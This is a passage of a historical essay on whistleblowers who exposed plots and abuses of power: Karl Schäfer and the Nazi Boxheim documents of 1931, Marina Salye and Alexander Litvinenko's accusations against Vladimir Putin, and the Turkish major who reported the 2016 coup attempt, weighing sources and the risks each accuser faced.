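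Wilhelm Leuschner, the Social Democrat who ran the Hesse interior ministry, ordered searches in Darmstadt the same day, and they confirmed that the papers were genuine. He then gave the material to the press. *Vorwärts*, the Social Democratic newspaper, printed it on 26 November under the headline "Hesse's bloody plans", and newspapers from the communist left to the conservative right protested.

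Knigge-Tesche notes in *Politischer Widerstand gegen die NS-Diktatur in Hessen* that those who published the papers wanted to alert the public to the Nazis' violent plans, but Hesse had already voted on 15 November. The Nazis had won 37.1% of the vote and 27 seats, far more than any other party. If the papers had been published ten days earlier, voters could have taken them into account.

### A disavowal and a slow acquittal

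The Nazi press first called the papers forgeries. On 27 November Hermann Göring, on Hitler's instructions, assured Wilhelm Groener, the minister responsible for both the army and the interior, that the leadership had nothing to do with them. Hitler told foreign journalists on 4 December that a party that could count on 15 million voters had no need to break the law. The party provisionally suspended the men who had met at the Boxheim, and an internal inquiry under Hans Frank, its leading lawyer, came to nothing. In private Hitler was friendly to Best and teased him for bringing bad luck. On 9 December he forbade members, on pain of expulsion, to discuss how the party might seize power, which made another leak less likely.

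The chief national prosecutor, Karl Werner, had by then largely settled the legal question. Aish's *Hitler and The Boxheim Documents* quotes his announcement, the day after the papers appeared, that Best's measures were "not directed against any government holding office now". He added that the searches had not been his idea. The national justice ministry agreed. High treason required an intention to overthrow the government by force, and Best had written only about what would happen after communists had done so. Brüning admitted in his memoirs that he had encouraged Werner to play the matter down.

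Best defended himself with the same reasoning the prosecutor used, and historians disagree about how sincere he was. Christian Striefler accepts that the drafts were a precaution against a communist takeover, but adds that many Nazis expected such a rising to bring them to power sooner. Ulrich Herbert, Best's biographer, thinks Best used the prospect of a communist rising as a ploy to present a dictatorship as self-defence. The text supports Herbert's view, because a plan to rescue the republic from communists would provide for its ministers to return, and Best's proclamation instead made the SA's leaders alone responsible for their choice of means.

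The state still suspended Best from his post and opened treason proceedings. The decision to try him surprised even Jewish circles, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *To Bring to Trial Author of Boxheim Document*. Meanwhile, the newly elected Hesse parliament gave him seats on its legislative commission and on the state's supreme court. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Author of Hessian Starve Out Jews Plans for Hitlerist Regime Made Immune* concluded that a judge's immunity now protected him, but the case dragged on. Leuschner asked for a public trial, hoping to show the country what the party intended, but did not get one. In May 1932, while the case was still open, Best published the documents himself with his own comments. On 12 October the court cleared him for lack of evidence.

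Those who attended the Boxheim meetings and kept quiet therefore faced almost no consequences. Any other Nazi with damaging knowledge could see that the state would not punish silence.

### Who wanted a ban, and who wanted a partner

Werner read the law narrowly, but the law was already weak. The historian Gerhard Schulz explains the legal background in his introduction to *Staat und NSDAP 1930-1932* (Maurer and Wengst, 1977), a collection of government papers on the Nazis from the Brüning years. Parliament passed a law to protect the republic in 1922, after right-wing assassins murdered two leading politicians. The law expired in July 1929 because its supporters could not find a two-thirds majority to extend it, and a weaker version replaced it in March 1930. Lawyers also read the constitution's guarantee of free expression so broadly that it covered party uniforms. Officials were free to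 profess opposition to the state that employed them.

The historian Heinrich August Winkler puts more weight on sympathy for the Nazis. He contrasts the calm of the prosecutors and the national government in the Boxheim affair with their zeal against critics on the left, and concludes that parts of the judiciary and the senior civil service had already sided with the Nazis. A case in Schulz's introduction complicates that contrast. In 1920 a Berlin prosecutor declined to charge leaders of a left-wing party who had spoken of violent class struggle, reasoning that their meeting served "theoretical discussions" and that he could not prove intent. This suggests that treating violent plans as mere talk was an established legal habit that sympathetic officials could easily use, though a single case from eleven years earlier does not refute Winkler.

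The government failed to act even though it already had evidence that the Nazis might seek power illegally. In April 1930 Kuntze, an official of the national interior ministry, gave intelligence officers from the German states a long survey of the party. It quoted a regional leader who had told a rally in Breslau that if ballot papers no longer worked, fists would. It also quoted Alfred Rosenberg, the editor of the party newspaper, who had written that the movement neither expected nor wished to win a majority. Kuntze concluded that the Nazis could not hope to reach their goal by legal means. Schäfer added a set of orders, ready for signature, from a named official.

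By late 1931 ministers disagreed about what to do. Leuschner and Carl Severing, the Social Democrat who controlled the Prussian police as that state's interior minister, wanted to prosecute the party for high treason and ban it. Groener and his chief political adviser, General Kurt von Schleicher, wanted to tame it by drawing it into lawful politics and, eventually, a share of government. They planned to make the SA harmless by absorbing it into a military sports association under state supervision. Brüning needed Nazi cooperation over the presidency, because Hindenburg's term ended in 1932. A treason trial would have wrecked Groener and Schleicher's policy, which depended on Hitler meaning his promise to act legally.

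The papers that Maurer and Wengst published show how far the two camps had moved apart that winter. Groener told the officials who pooled intelligence about the party to leave political judgements out of their reports. The Prussian representative protested that his government held the opposite view, and the group never met again. On 11 December Severing told Brüning's office that he would arrest Hitler to stop another interview with the foreign press, and that the government could prevent the arrest only by emergency decree under Article 48. Brüning's state secretary talked him out of it. Schulz doubts that an arrest would have achieved anything and thinks it would probably have made the situation much worse.

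Groener changed his mind in the spring, partly because of another insider. Walther Stennes, a former police captain and SA leader, secretly told an interior ministry official about the SA's mobilisation plans. Severing's police searched party offices on 17 March and found signs of preparations for an alert, but could not prove its purpose or date. In April Groener wrote to Brüning that further hesitation would make matters worse and that the SA would one day drag the party into illegality. The government banned the SA on 13 April 1932, almost five months after Schäfer went to the police.

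By then the SA was ready for the ban. Prussian officials reported that its units had known about it in advance, and blamed a leak from the national government. Schulz considers the leak unproven, since ministers had been arguing about the ban for days. Brüning's government fell at the end of May, and his successor, Franz von Papen, lifted the ban in June. In July Papen removed the Prussian government under Article 48, the power Severing had mentioned in December, so Severing no longer controlled any police when the court cleared Best in October.

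### Both men after January 1933

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Hitler's government then replaced the remaining state governments with commissioners, mainly to gain command of the police. Hesse still had a Social Democratic caretaker government, with Leuschner running its interior ministry. After the takeover, Best received command of the entire Hesse police, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Consternation Over Appointment of Notorious Anti Semite* reported. Some people hoped that office would make him more responsible.

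Schäfer was shot in July 1933. Two New Zealand newspaper reports of 19 July, *Body on Railway Line* (Stratford Evening Post, 1933) and *Nazi Ex-Leader Killed* (Taranaki Daily News, 1933), carry the same Press Association cable from Berlin, dated 18 July, so they count as one source. According to the cable, he had four bullet wounds, and the killers had thrown his body from a bridge onto a railway line after his "protective arrest", a form of detention that no judge had to approve. His wife and child had become homeless.

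That cable is wrong on two points. It says that Schäfer "concocted" the documents as a Nazi leader in 1931, and that he left the party and gave them to the police only after the Nazis came to power. But German newspapers had printed the documents in November 1931, and Best had published them in 1932 as his own work. The cable's details of the killing may be right, since they were fresh news and historians agree that the murder took place that month, but its account of Schäfer's past can't be trusted. It names Schäfer, who exposed the plan, as its author and leaves out Best, whose police now controlled Hesse. It is unknown whether anyone in Berlin intended this.

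Other accounts omit Schäfer. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency wrote that the papers had been discovered in the Nazi headquarters in Hesse, and Aish says that the police found them. Leuschner's searches probably explain the confusion. As a result, some of the people who most wanted the plan known did not know that an insider had taken a risk to reveal it.

Best prospered under the Nazi regime. He ran the legal and administrative department of the Gestapo, the secret police, and served as deputy to Reinhard Heydrich. In June 1934 he oversaw arrests in southern Germany during Hitler's purge of the SA, the force that his Boxheim plan would have put in charge of the state. He helped choose leaders for the Einsatzgruppen, the squads that carried out mass murder in occupied territory, and from 1942 to 1945 he was Germany's chief representative in occupied Denmark. A Danish court sentenced him to death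 in 1948, but an appeal reduced the sentence to 12 years, and Denmark released him in 1951. A court acquitted him of Schäfer's murder in 1950, so who ordered it remains an open question. He died in 1989, aged 85.

Leuschner also suffered. The Nazis imprisoned him in 1933 and executed him in 1944 for his part in the plot against Hitler.

### What Schäfer could have known

In November 1931 Schäfer had good reasons to expect an armed takeover to fail. Hitler's attempt in Munich in 1923 had collapsed when the police opened fire. The army obeyed the government, and Social Democrats controlled the police in Prussia and Hesse. Frankfurt belonged to Prussia, so the police who received his evidence answered to a minister who wanted to act on it.

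But Schäfer's safety depended, as in the payoff formula, on whether the accused would come to rule, and they could do that even if Best's plan failed. More than a third of Hesse's voters had just chosen the Nazi party, and the chancellor was seeking its cooperation. Schäfer had to forecast how far the people he was accusing would rise, as Vladimir Putin's accusers later would. A careful observer might have put the chance of a successful putsch very low and the chance of Nazis in government within a few years at perhaps one in three or better. Schäfer didn't have to guess how such a government would treat its enemies, because Best had written it down.

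He may still have underestimated the danger, since few people in 1931 imagined that a coalition government would escape all control so quickly. If he expected Nazi ministers to remain answerable to the courts and the army, he would have feared dismissal or a libel suit. Leaving Germany in early 1933 might have been sensible, but the cable describes a family without a home, which suggests that he may not have been able to afford it.

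### How close the exposure came

Schäfer's disclosure is most likely to have changed the outcome in Hesse. The Nazis needed the Catholic Centre Party to govern there, and on 11 December its Hessian branch publicly rejected most of their conditions for a coalition and demanded that they renounce armed force. The Boxheim documents must have made it easier to refuse. Without a coalition, the Social Democrats stayed on as caretakers and kept control of the police until 1933, so the disclosure may have delayed Nazi control of Hesse by more than a year.

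Schäfer's disclosure came nowhere near stopping the Nazis nationally. Its best chance was as grounds for banning the SA at once, while the public was still angry and the SA had less warning. Groener might have agreed in November 1931 if he had already held the views he reached in April 1932. Even then, Hindenburg and his next chancellor could have lifted the ban, as Papen did with the April ban. A treason conviction would have removed one regional official whom Hitler had already disowned in public.

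Schäfer had also exposed a method of taking power that the party turned out not to need. His papers were strong evidence that some Nazis planned to rule by shooting people, but the accusation put to the prosecutors was that they planned to take office by force. Hitler could deny that accusation with some plausibility, and his denial helped conservatives to ignore the evidence of planned shootings. The Centre Party's newspaper *Germania* came closest to the right issue. It argued that legality mattered less than whether the Nazi leaders would tolerate officials who prepared such methods of government. It asked Hitler to expel Best, but he did not.

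## Russia 1992 to 2012: two accusers and Vladimir Putin's rise

In 1992 Marina Salye accused Vladimir Putin, a municipal official whom few people outside St Petersburg had heard of, whereas Schäfer had accused members of a party that was already a national force. Eight years later Putin was president of Russia, and Salye moved to a remote village and stopped talking about him. Alexander Litvinenko, an officer in the Russian security service, publicly accused his superiors in 1998, a few months after Putin became head of the service. He fled to Britain, where he died of radiation poisoning in 2006.

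Salye first complained about export contracts and Litvinenko about illegal orders, so neither began by exposing a coup. Putin became president through a series of appointments and then an election. But both accusers ended up in the same position as an insider who exposes a coup that then succeeds, with a man they had angered in charge of the prosecutors and the security service.

### Salye's inquiry

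Salye was a geologist who helped to lead the democracy movement in Leningrad, as St Petersburg was then called, in the late 1980s. In 1990 voters elected her to the city council and to the Russian parliament, and she chaired the council's commission on food. She never worked for Putin or his committee, so she was an outside investigator whom he could not dismiss.

Putin had served in the KGB, the Soviet security service, before he went to work for the mayor, Anatoly Sobchak. He ran the city's committee for foreign economic relations. Food was so short that it was rationed, and the committee licensed companies to export oil products, timber and rare metals on condition that they brought back food. In *Putin's Old Nemesis Speaks Out After Decade Of Silence*, an interview with the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), Salye says the metals left the country "and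 the food never arrived".

The council set up a commission under Salye and another councillor, Yuri Gladkov. It asked Putin for the contracts, and he refused. After a subpoena he released 12 of them, according to the Wilson Center's *Has Vladimir Putin Always Been Corrupt?*, a summary of a 2012 talk by the political scientist Karen Dawisha. The commission found that Putin had signed contracts before he had the authority to, and that the contracts set commissions of 25 to 50%. Companies that failed to deliver faced little or no penalty. Sturdee (2012), in *Marina Salye*, adds that Putin's committee never put the deals out to tender and often undervalued the raw materials, which left more profit for the middlemen. One of the companies was registered in the same building as the committee.

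Estimates of the loss cluster around $100 million. The Guardian's *Marina Salye obituary* reports that Salye and Gladkov could prove $92 million in losses, and that she suspected another $900 million but could not prove it.

Coalson (2022), in *Marina Salye The St. Petersburg Lawmaker Who Became Putin's First Accuser*, points out that Salye's report accused Putin and his deputy, Aleksandr Anikin, only of failures of oversight, and asked the mayor to dismiss them both. People often remember it as an accusation of theft, but the papers established only who had signed the licences and did not show who ended up with the money.

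Sobchak refused to dismiss Putin and, according to the archive of Salye's papers at Miami University in Ohio, promoted him. The council sent its findings to prosecutors, who did not take up the case. Federal inspectors did investigate. Anastasia Kirilenko, a journalist who later interviewed Salye, writes in openDemocracy's *Fair exchange is no robbery* that a team of more than 30 came to St Petersburg and that President Boris Yeltsin summoned Putin to Moscow. The chief inspector has since spoken of "some fairly serious misdemeanours", but the government never acted on them. When Radio Liberty asked for the file years later, the presidential administration replied that its archive no longer had the documents. Salye also lost the positions she could have used to press the case when Sobchak abolished the city council and Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in 1993.

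Putin denied wrongdoing in *First Person*, a book for his 2000 election campaign, and blamed the companies. Part of that defence is reasonable, since the early 1990s were chaotic and a careless official could have signed the same contracts as a corrupt one. But he also claimed that his committee had issued no licences, and Salye had copies of documents that contradict this, some with Putin's signature.

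### Ten years of silence

Salye published more about the affair in a book in 1996, the year Putin moved to Moscow. Yeltsin made him head of the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, in 1998 and prime minister in August 1999. On 30 December 1999 a reporter from NTV, then a private television station, came to ask Salye about the old contracts. Yeltsin resigned the next day and Putin became acting president. Foreign journalists called her throughout January. She described Putin in an article as the president of a corrupt oligarchy and endorsed another candidate, the governor of Samara. Putin won the election in March, and Salye moved to a village in the Pskov region, near the Estonian border. From then on she either declined interviews or warned journalists that she would not discuss Putin.

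The insider's rule shows how much her position had changed. Suppose, as in the worked example, that a hostile president's revenge would mean a loss of 1,000 for her. If the chance in 1992 that Putin would ever become president was one in 10,000, her expected loss from accusing him was 0.1, and she was right to ignore it. By January 2000 the chance was perhaps nine in ten and the expected loss 900, though the evidence was the same. Anonymity could not help her because Putin already knew who she was. She could still choose whether to repeat the accusation, and the choice deserved careful thought if he cared more about current critics than about those from eight years before.

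Salye and the people who knew her gave different reasons for her silence. In her 2010 interview with RFE/RL, she said she had thought "They're going to kill me" and that her companion Natasha was very frightened. She had gone to see Sergei Yushenkov, a liberal member of parliament she hoped to form an alliance with, and in his office she saw someone she never wanted to meet under any circumstances. She would not name the person. She said nobody had ever threatened her directly, and denied a rumour that Putin had sent her a telegram wishing her good health and the opportunity to use it.

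In The Guardian's stronger version, she told the writer Masha Gessen that someone in Yushenkov's office had threatened her. Sturdee writes that informers were following her meetings with Yushenkov. In the first-hand interview, which deserves the most weight, she describes an encounter that she took as a warning. The versions could be compatible if she regarded the person's presence as a threat, but that is a guess.

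A gunman killed Yushenkov in April 2003. Some accounts give his death as part of the reason for her silence, but she had stopped speaking about three years earlier, so it could at most have confirmed her fears. It may not have done even that, because a Moscow court later convicted a politician from a rival wing of his party of ordering the murder.

Salye also seems to have given up hope. In an obituary that Coalson quotes, her friend Tatyana Dorutina recalled that when Putin came to power, Salye said there was "no point in being a politician anymore" because his regime was there to stay. In the rule's terms, she no longer expected an exposure to be pivotal. Fear and a sense of futility would both have discouraged her from speaking out, and nothing she said shows which mattered more.

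### The papers in the village

Salye took copies of the commission's documents with her. They became more valuable over time because the council no longer existed and the Kremlin no longer had its file. Kirilenko first telephoned her in 2008. Gessen began looking for her at about the same time and took two years to get an invitation. Gessen's tribute to Salye, excerpted on the website of the lawyer Robert Amsterdam, describes Salye's companion fetching box after box of papers in a pink wooden house.

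Both journalists met Salye in 2010, when Putin was prime minister. Kirilenko's interview drew thousands of comments, and Radio Liberty published the most revealing documents. Some of the export licences named a company where Gennady Timchenko was working when they were issued. Timchenko was a friend of Putin and, by 2010, one of Russia's richest men. He told other news outlets that Radio Liberty had misinterpreted the documents. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the Salye report old news and said that repeated checks had discredited it. No Russian prosecutor asked either man about the documents.

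Salye signed a petition for Putin's resignation that year, and on 4 February 2012 she spoke to a large rally in St Petersburg. She died of a heart attack on 21 March, aged 77, two weeks after Putin won a third term. Friends put scans of her papers on Facebook within days, and Miami University copied them to its own website in case they disappeared.

The evidence that silence kept her alive is thin. She criticised Putin openly for the last two years of her life, and nobody is known to have harmed her. Gladkov, her co-investigator, died in 2007 of a rapidly progressing degenerative disease of the nervous system. Salye and others said that it resembled poisoning, and The Guardian writes that he was apparently poisoned, but no public test or inquiry has established that. Silence certainly made her less of a nuisance to Putin, but it is unknown whether he would otherwise have punished a retired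 geologist.

### Litvinenko's accusation

Litvinenko joined the KGB in 1988 and later worked for the FSB, which in 1997 assigned him to a secret unit called URPO. *The Litvinenko Inquiry* (Owen, 2016), the report of a British public inquiry led by the judge Sir Robert Owen, describes three orders that Litvinenko said he received there: to assault a former officer who was suing the FSB, to kidnap a Chechen businessman, and to kill Boris Berezovsky, a tycoon close to Yeltsin. Owen made no finding on the exact words of the last order. Litvinenko stated in 1998 that the unit's deputy head had instructed him to "physically exterminate" Berezovsky, but Litvinenko's widow, Marina, at first told the inquiry that the deputy head had only asked whether he could do it.

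Litvinenko tried nearly every official channel before going to the press. He warned Berezovsky, a friend since 1994, and brought colleagues to confirm the story. They went to Yeltsin's deputy chief of staff and then filed a complaint with the military prosecutors. Three of them recorded their allegations on video in case they were arrested or killed. The director of the FSB told the officers to withdraw their allegations, but they refused.

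In mid-1998 Yeltsin replaced that director with Putin. Berezovsky considered Putin a friend who might reform the service, and arranged for Litvinenko to brief him. The alleged orders dated from before Putin's arrival, so his role was to judge the dispute. But Litvinenko distrusted Putin because, while investigating a St Petersburg crime gang, he had become convinced that KGB officials, including Putin, were colluding with it.

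The military prosecutors closed the case in October after finding no crime. On 17 November 1998 Litvinenko repeated his accusations at a press conference in Moscow. He showed his face, while four colleagues from the unit wore ski masks or sunglasses. Putin criticised them publicly, and in December the FSB dismissed every officer who had taken part.

The authorities arrested Litvinenko in March 1999 for allegedly assaulting a suspect, and he spent eight months in prison. According to Marina Litvinenko, the investigator told her that the press conference was the real reason for his arrest and that there would be other charges if these failed. A military court acquitted him in November, and FSB officers arrested him again in the courtroom. The second case collapsed when he proved he had been elsewhere on the day of the alleged offence. The investigator then brought a third case, to be tried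 behind closed doors about 300 kilometres from Moscow.

In 1999, Russian courts were still independent enough to acquit Litvinenko, whom the FSB wanted in prison. The acquittal did him little good, because the state could prosecute him repeatedly. Theranos later used the threat of legal bills against Tyler Shultz in much the same way, but a company cannot jail its critics while a case is pending.

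### Flight and exile

Litvinenko slipped into Georgia in the autumn of 2000, while his wife and son flew to Spain as if on holiday. They met in Turkey. American diplomats there turned the family down, and a friend of Litvinenko's said the embassy in Georgia had already done so. The family then bought tickets from Istanbul to Georgia via London, a route that needed no visa, and on 1 November Litvinenko asked a police officer at Heathrow for asylum. Britain granted it in May 2001. Berezovsky, who had himself fallen out with Putin, paid for the escape. One helper put his own costs at $130,000, far more than most insiders could find at short notice. Berezovsky also gave the family a home and Litvinenko an income, but the friendship was dangerous because the Russian government regarded Berezovsky as an arch-enemy.

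In the spring of 2001, one of the officers from the press conference telephoned with a message from the investigator that Litvinenko would come back in a body bag if he did not come home by himself. Another former colleague, Alexander Gusak, had backed the allegations on video in 1998, but in 2007 he said on the radio that Litvinenko had deserved execution.

Litvinenko's accusations grew more serious in exile. With the writer Yuri Felshtinsky he published *Blowing Up Russia*, which blamed the FSB for the bombs that killed nearly 300 people in Russian apartment blocks in September 1999. The government had blamed Chechen separatists, and public support for the war that followed helped Putin win the presidency. The historian Robert Service told the inquiry that the book's case was unproven but more likely than not to be right. If it is right, Putin owed his office partly to mass murder. The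 book is the closest that either accuser came to alleging a seizure of power, but Litvinenko had pieced its case together afterwards, without inside knowledge of the bombings. Yushenkov, the politician whom Salye had visited, helped set up a commission in Moscow on the bombings, and Litvinenko appeared before it by video link.

Litvinenko became a British citizen on 13 October 2006, which made him feel safer. Three days later two Russians, Andrei Lugovoy and Dmitry Kovtun, tried to poison him, according to findings listed by ITV (2016). On 1 November they put polonium-210, a radioactive substance, into a teapot at a London hotel, and he drank from it. He died on 23 November.

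### The inquiry and the denial

The British government was slow to investigate whether Russia was responsible. The home secretary at first refused a public inquiry and changed her mind only after Marina Litvinenko, at considerable financial risk, challenged the refusal in the High Court. The inquiry opened in 2014, and Owen published his report in January 2016.

Owen wrote "I am sure" where the evidence met the standard of a criminal trial, and "I find" where something was more likely than not. He was sure that Lugovoy and Kovtun knew they were using a deadly poison and meant to kill, according to IBTimes UK's *Alexander Litvinenko inquiry opens*. He thought it strongly probable that the FSB had directed Lugovoy. His best-known conclusion, which UK Human Rights Blog (2016) reproduces, is that the operation "was probably approved by Mr Patrushev and also by President Putin". Nikolai Patrushev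 was head of the FSB at the time. The finding about Putin therefore rests on the lower standard. It also rests partly on evidence that Owen heard in closed session, so outsiders cannot fully check it. An inquiry of this kind cannot convict anyone.

Both suspects denied involvement, and Russia refused to extradite them. Fortune's *Vladimir Putin probably approved spy murder, U.K. court says* (2016) reports that Lugovoy called the findings "absurd". Peskov said the case was not among the topics that interested the Kremlin, according to TimesLIVE's *Putin ‘probably approved’ Litvinenko poisoning, British inquiry says* (2016). In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for the killing, and Russia rejected that judgment too.

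Owen wrote that the events of 1998 may have contributed to Litvinenko's death, but the inquiry did not establish that he died because of the press conference. The Press and Journal lists several motives that Owen considered, among them Litvinenko's disclosures about the FSB before he left Russia, his campaigning in Britain, his relationship with British intelligence and a personal antagonism with Putin.

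More than half of the Russians polled by the Levada Center rejected the inquiry's conclusions, according to The New York Review of Books. The Russian journalist Alexander Baunov, quoted in the same article, observed that Russians who did believe the state had ordered the killing saw the killers as heroes who had punished a traitor.

### What exile could and could not do

A company can usually do little to an employee who has left. Leaving Russia put Litvinenko beyond the reach of its courts, and Britain refused to send him back, so for six years he could publish what he liked. But asylum, which protects a person from arrest and extradition, gave him much weaker protection against two men who entered Britain on valid visas and used a poison that doctors did not identify until he was dying.

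Other exiles in Litvinenko's circle survived. Felshtinsky, who led the writing of *Blowing Up Russia*, gave evidence to Owen in 2015, as did Akhmed Zakayev, a Chechen leader and neighbour of Litvinenko whom the Russian government accused of terrorism. Unlike them, Litvinenko had been an FSB officer, and the anger against him was mostly about that. The day after he died, a member of the Russian parliament told the chamber that the traitor had received the punishment he deserved. An insider may therefore be in more danger abroad than an outsider who makes the same accusation, though three people are too few to prove it.

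Exile made some vindication possible for Litvinenko. A British judge could investigate the Russian state's part in his killing only because he died in London, and the Russian state never investigated it. Salye stayed in Russia, and the only official body that ever upheld her findings was the city council of 1992. Prosecutors opened two criminal cases over other dealings from Putin's years in St Petersburg, but they delayed them for years and eventually dropped them. Dawisha said that by the time a case could have come to trial, Putin "was able to claim presidential immunity".

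## Turkey 2016: the major who reported the coup

Salye and Litvinenko accused a man who went on to rule their country. The Turkish army pilot known as Major O.K. reported a coup that had failed by the next morning. The government he had helped save then expelled him from the army.

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Soldiers closed the Bosphorus Bridge, aircraft bombed parliament and about 250 people died. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States. Erdoğan's party had been on good terms with Gülen until late 2013, when corruption investigations reached Erdoğan's family, and in May 2016 the government designated Gülen's movement a terrorist organisation. Gülen denied any part in the coup. Most of those who have written about O.K., the major who reported the coup,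 have a stake in the dispute between Erdoğan and Gülen, so their affiliations matter in judging their accounts.

### From a holiday camp to the intelligence service

O.K. told his story to two Ankara prosecutors on 11 August 2016. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish major says he notified intelligence agency of possible coup attempt* summarises the record. He had met Gülen's followers in a school dormitory, and they had given him the code name Tarık and once taken him to see Gülen. He said he stopped going to their meetings after 2014. He was on holiday with his family on 13 July 2016 when his battalion commander, Major Deniz Aldemir, rang to say he must be on duty that Friday.

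On the Friday, Aldemir spoke to O.K. in a car, with O.K.'s phone off and the radio turned up. Aldemir said he knew O.K. was "from the movement". He said that he would use a helicopter that night to seize Hakan Fidan, the head of the National Intelligence Organization (MİT), and that O.K. would fly with another pilot, Murat Bolat. He also said that a lot of blood would be shed. O.K. told the prosecutors he understood that something against the country was about to happen.

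He left the base without permission at about 13:55, texted Aldemir that he could not fly and took a taxi to MİT's headquarters, arriving at about 14:20. Hürriyet Daily News' *New details on tipoff to MİT on July 15* describes what followed. Two officers questioned him, then three, then four. They had him call Aldemir, who told him to come back. They then proposed sending him back to the base with a listening device, and he agreed after some hesitation.

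At the base he found no night flights on the schedule and reported this to his MİT contact, whose code name was "pastry cook". Then Aldemir called him to fly at once. In the waiting room he saw crews gathering, some in civilian clothes, and a table covered with body armour, night-vision goggles and ammunition. A commander announced that they would fly to Akıncı, the air base the plotters were using. O.K. slipped outside and rang the pastry cook, who told him to leave. He walked out through the main gate and caught a minibus to a meeting point. MİT officers drove him around Ankara for two hours because fighting kept them from taking him to headquarters. At about half past midnight they had him ring Bolat, who cursed him for staying out of the coup.

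O.K.'s second warning probably came too late to matter, so any effect he had on the coup came from what he said in the afternoon. Two generals were inspecting the base that evening, and the last of them left at 21:36. If the preparations began only after that, the plotters had already captured the head of the armed forces.

### What the generals did with the warning

Fidan telephoned the deputy chief of the general staff, Yaşar Güler, at 16:16, about two hours after O.K. reached MİT. The time of the call comes from Uludağ's *The enigma of the coup tip-off officer*, an article for the opposition daily Cumhuriyet that draws on the indictment of officers from O.K.'s base. One of Fidan's deputies reached the general staff's headquarters at 17:32, and Fidan followed at about 18:00. At 18:30 Hulusi Akar, the chief of the general staff, grounded all military aircraft, but the order took 35 minutes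 to reach the air force's operations centre.

Akar described the evening to prosecutors a few days later. Robert Amsterdam, a lawyer who has acted for the Turkish government, published a translation of his statement, the Ankara Chief Public Prosecutor's Office's *Record of Statement of the Complainant* (2016). Akar said he sent one general to O.K.'s base to investigate and another to an armoured division outside the capital, with orders to let no tank leave. Then he went back to work. At about 21:00 Major General Mehmet Dişli came in and announced that the operation was starting. Soldiers gagged and handcuffed Akar while his aide threatened to shoot him, then flew him to Akıncı.

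There the plotters tried what Singh calls "making a fact", and asked him to sign a declaration and read it on television. He refused.

### A coup that began early

The plotters had planned to start at 03:00 on 16 July but started at about 20:30 on the 15th. Cumhuriyet's *15 July's enigmatic figure escapes prosecution* attributes the change to Fidan's visit to military headquarters and Akar's flight ban, which made the plotters suspicious. Daily Sabah, a newspaper close to the government, gives the same times and much the same reason. The two papers agree on little else about that night, though both probably relied on the prosecutors' files.

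The early start hurt the plotters because people were still awake, so the authorities could react and crowds could fill the streets, according to experts cited by Daily Sabah. It also disrupted the plotters' own organisation. Al-Monitor's *How they blew the coup*, which draws on talks with senior officers and officials, reports that the commandos assigned to seize Erdoğan at the resort of Marmaris had handed in their phones and never learned of the new timetable. They arrived at about 03:00, the original time, after he had left. Their commander, Gökhan Şahin Sönmezateş, agreed that they arrived too late but told a court that somebody had deliberately kept them waiting for four hours, which implies a betrayal.

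Akar watched the result on television with his captors. By his account, Erdoğan's appeal to the crowd at Istanbul airport did the most to destroy their hopes. Akar had every reason to flatter the president, but the explanation is plausible. If the plotters had kept to their timetable, the commandos might have reached Erdoğan in his hotel while most of the country slept.

The coup might have failed even without O.K.'s report. According to the Turkish military, only 8,651 of its members took part, including cadets and conscripts, far fewer than the tenth of an army that Davidson thinks can be enough for a coup to succeed. Exposure normally works by bringing in someone who arrests the plotters, but in none of these accounts did anyone detain Aldemir that afternoon. Instead, the report led to a few visible precautions, which frightened the plotters into moving before they were ready. O.K. probably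 reduced their chances a good deal, and no other insider in these episodes has a better claim to have been pivotal.

### A coup or a kidnapping

When the two prosecutors pressed O.K. on whether he had warned of a coup, he said he remembered exactly saying "There may be a coup". Fidan and Akar both insist that he warned only of an attack on Fidan, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Was the tipoff about a coup or a kidnapping?* General Salih Zeki Çolak, the commander of the land forces, took notes at headquarters that support their account. According to the notes, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Three orders to prevent the coup attempt*, three helicopters would make unauthorised flights from 19:00 and someone would kidnap Fidan.

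Çolak's notes are good evidence of what MİT passed on, but he never heard O.K. directly. All three men may be telling the truth. O.K. had facts about a kidnapping and a guess about a coup, and MİT may have told the generals only the facts. Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts. O.K. needed credit when he spoke to the prosecutors, while Fidan and Akar would have to explain their weak response if they had known a coup was coming.

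Two pieces of evidence support O.K.'s account. Al-Monitor reported in the weeks after the coup, before this argument became heated, that MİT had received information about a possible coup attempt. Akar also ordered his tanks to stay in barracks, which makes little sense as protection against a kidnapping by helicopter. He told the prosecutors he had thought the information "could be part of a bigger plan". Yet according to Hürriyet Daily News' *How did NATO's second largest army fail to see a coup coming?*, he told a parliamentary commission in 2017 that the coup had surprised many people, including the state's institutions.

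A more clearly worded warning might have saved lives. General Ümit Dündar told the same commission that if word of a coup had reached the army, Akar could have given other orders and stopped it at the outset. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘Major O.K.’* uses his remark to argue that the public needs to know exactly what O.K. said.

The slow response could have been innocent. O.K. had walked in from the street and admitted to past membership of the network he was accusing, so MİT had to consider that someone had sent him to mislead it. Al-Monitor adds that MİT had received raw reports of coups before. Fidan and Akar also could not know which officers to trust, as Akar learned from his aide three hours later. These reasons explain the two hours before Fidan's call better than why, according to Cumhuriyet, neither he nor Akar directly informed Erdoğan or the prime minister.

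### The claim that the government staged it

Turkey's main opposition party, the CHP, called the events a "controlled coup" that the government had foreseen, failed to prevent and benefited from. Hürriyet Daily News' *Main opposition CHP says government knew but failed to stop coup* (2017) summarises the party's 307-page report. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Opposition accusations against gov’t on coup attempt*, the party's deputy chairman still named followers of Gülen as the people involved, although the phrase "controlled coup" suggests staging.

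*15 July Erdogans Coup* (2017), a report from Gülen's side, goes further and attributes the coup to Erdoğan himself. It relies heavily on the behaviour of Fidan, who met the top generals for hours the day before, walked out of military headquarters unhindered on the evening of the coup, never testified and kept his job.

The think tank TEPAV gives the best reply to the claim that the government staged the coup. The plotters detained the commanders most likely to resist, and the government lost control of the army for 10 to 12 hours. No military unit moved to put down the rising for the government before 06:00. If the government had controlled the coup, it would have had to choose all of this. The argument is persuasive, but it does not rule out that officials knew something earlier and handled it badly, which would also fit Fidan's silence.

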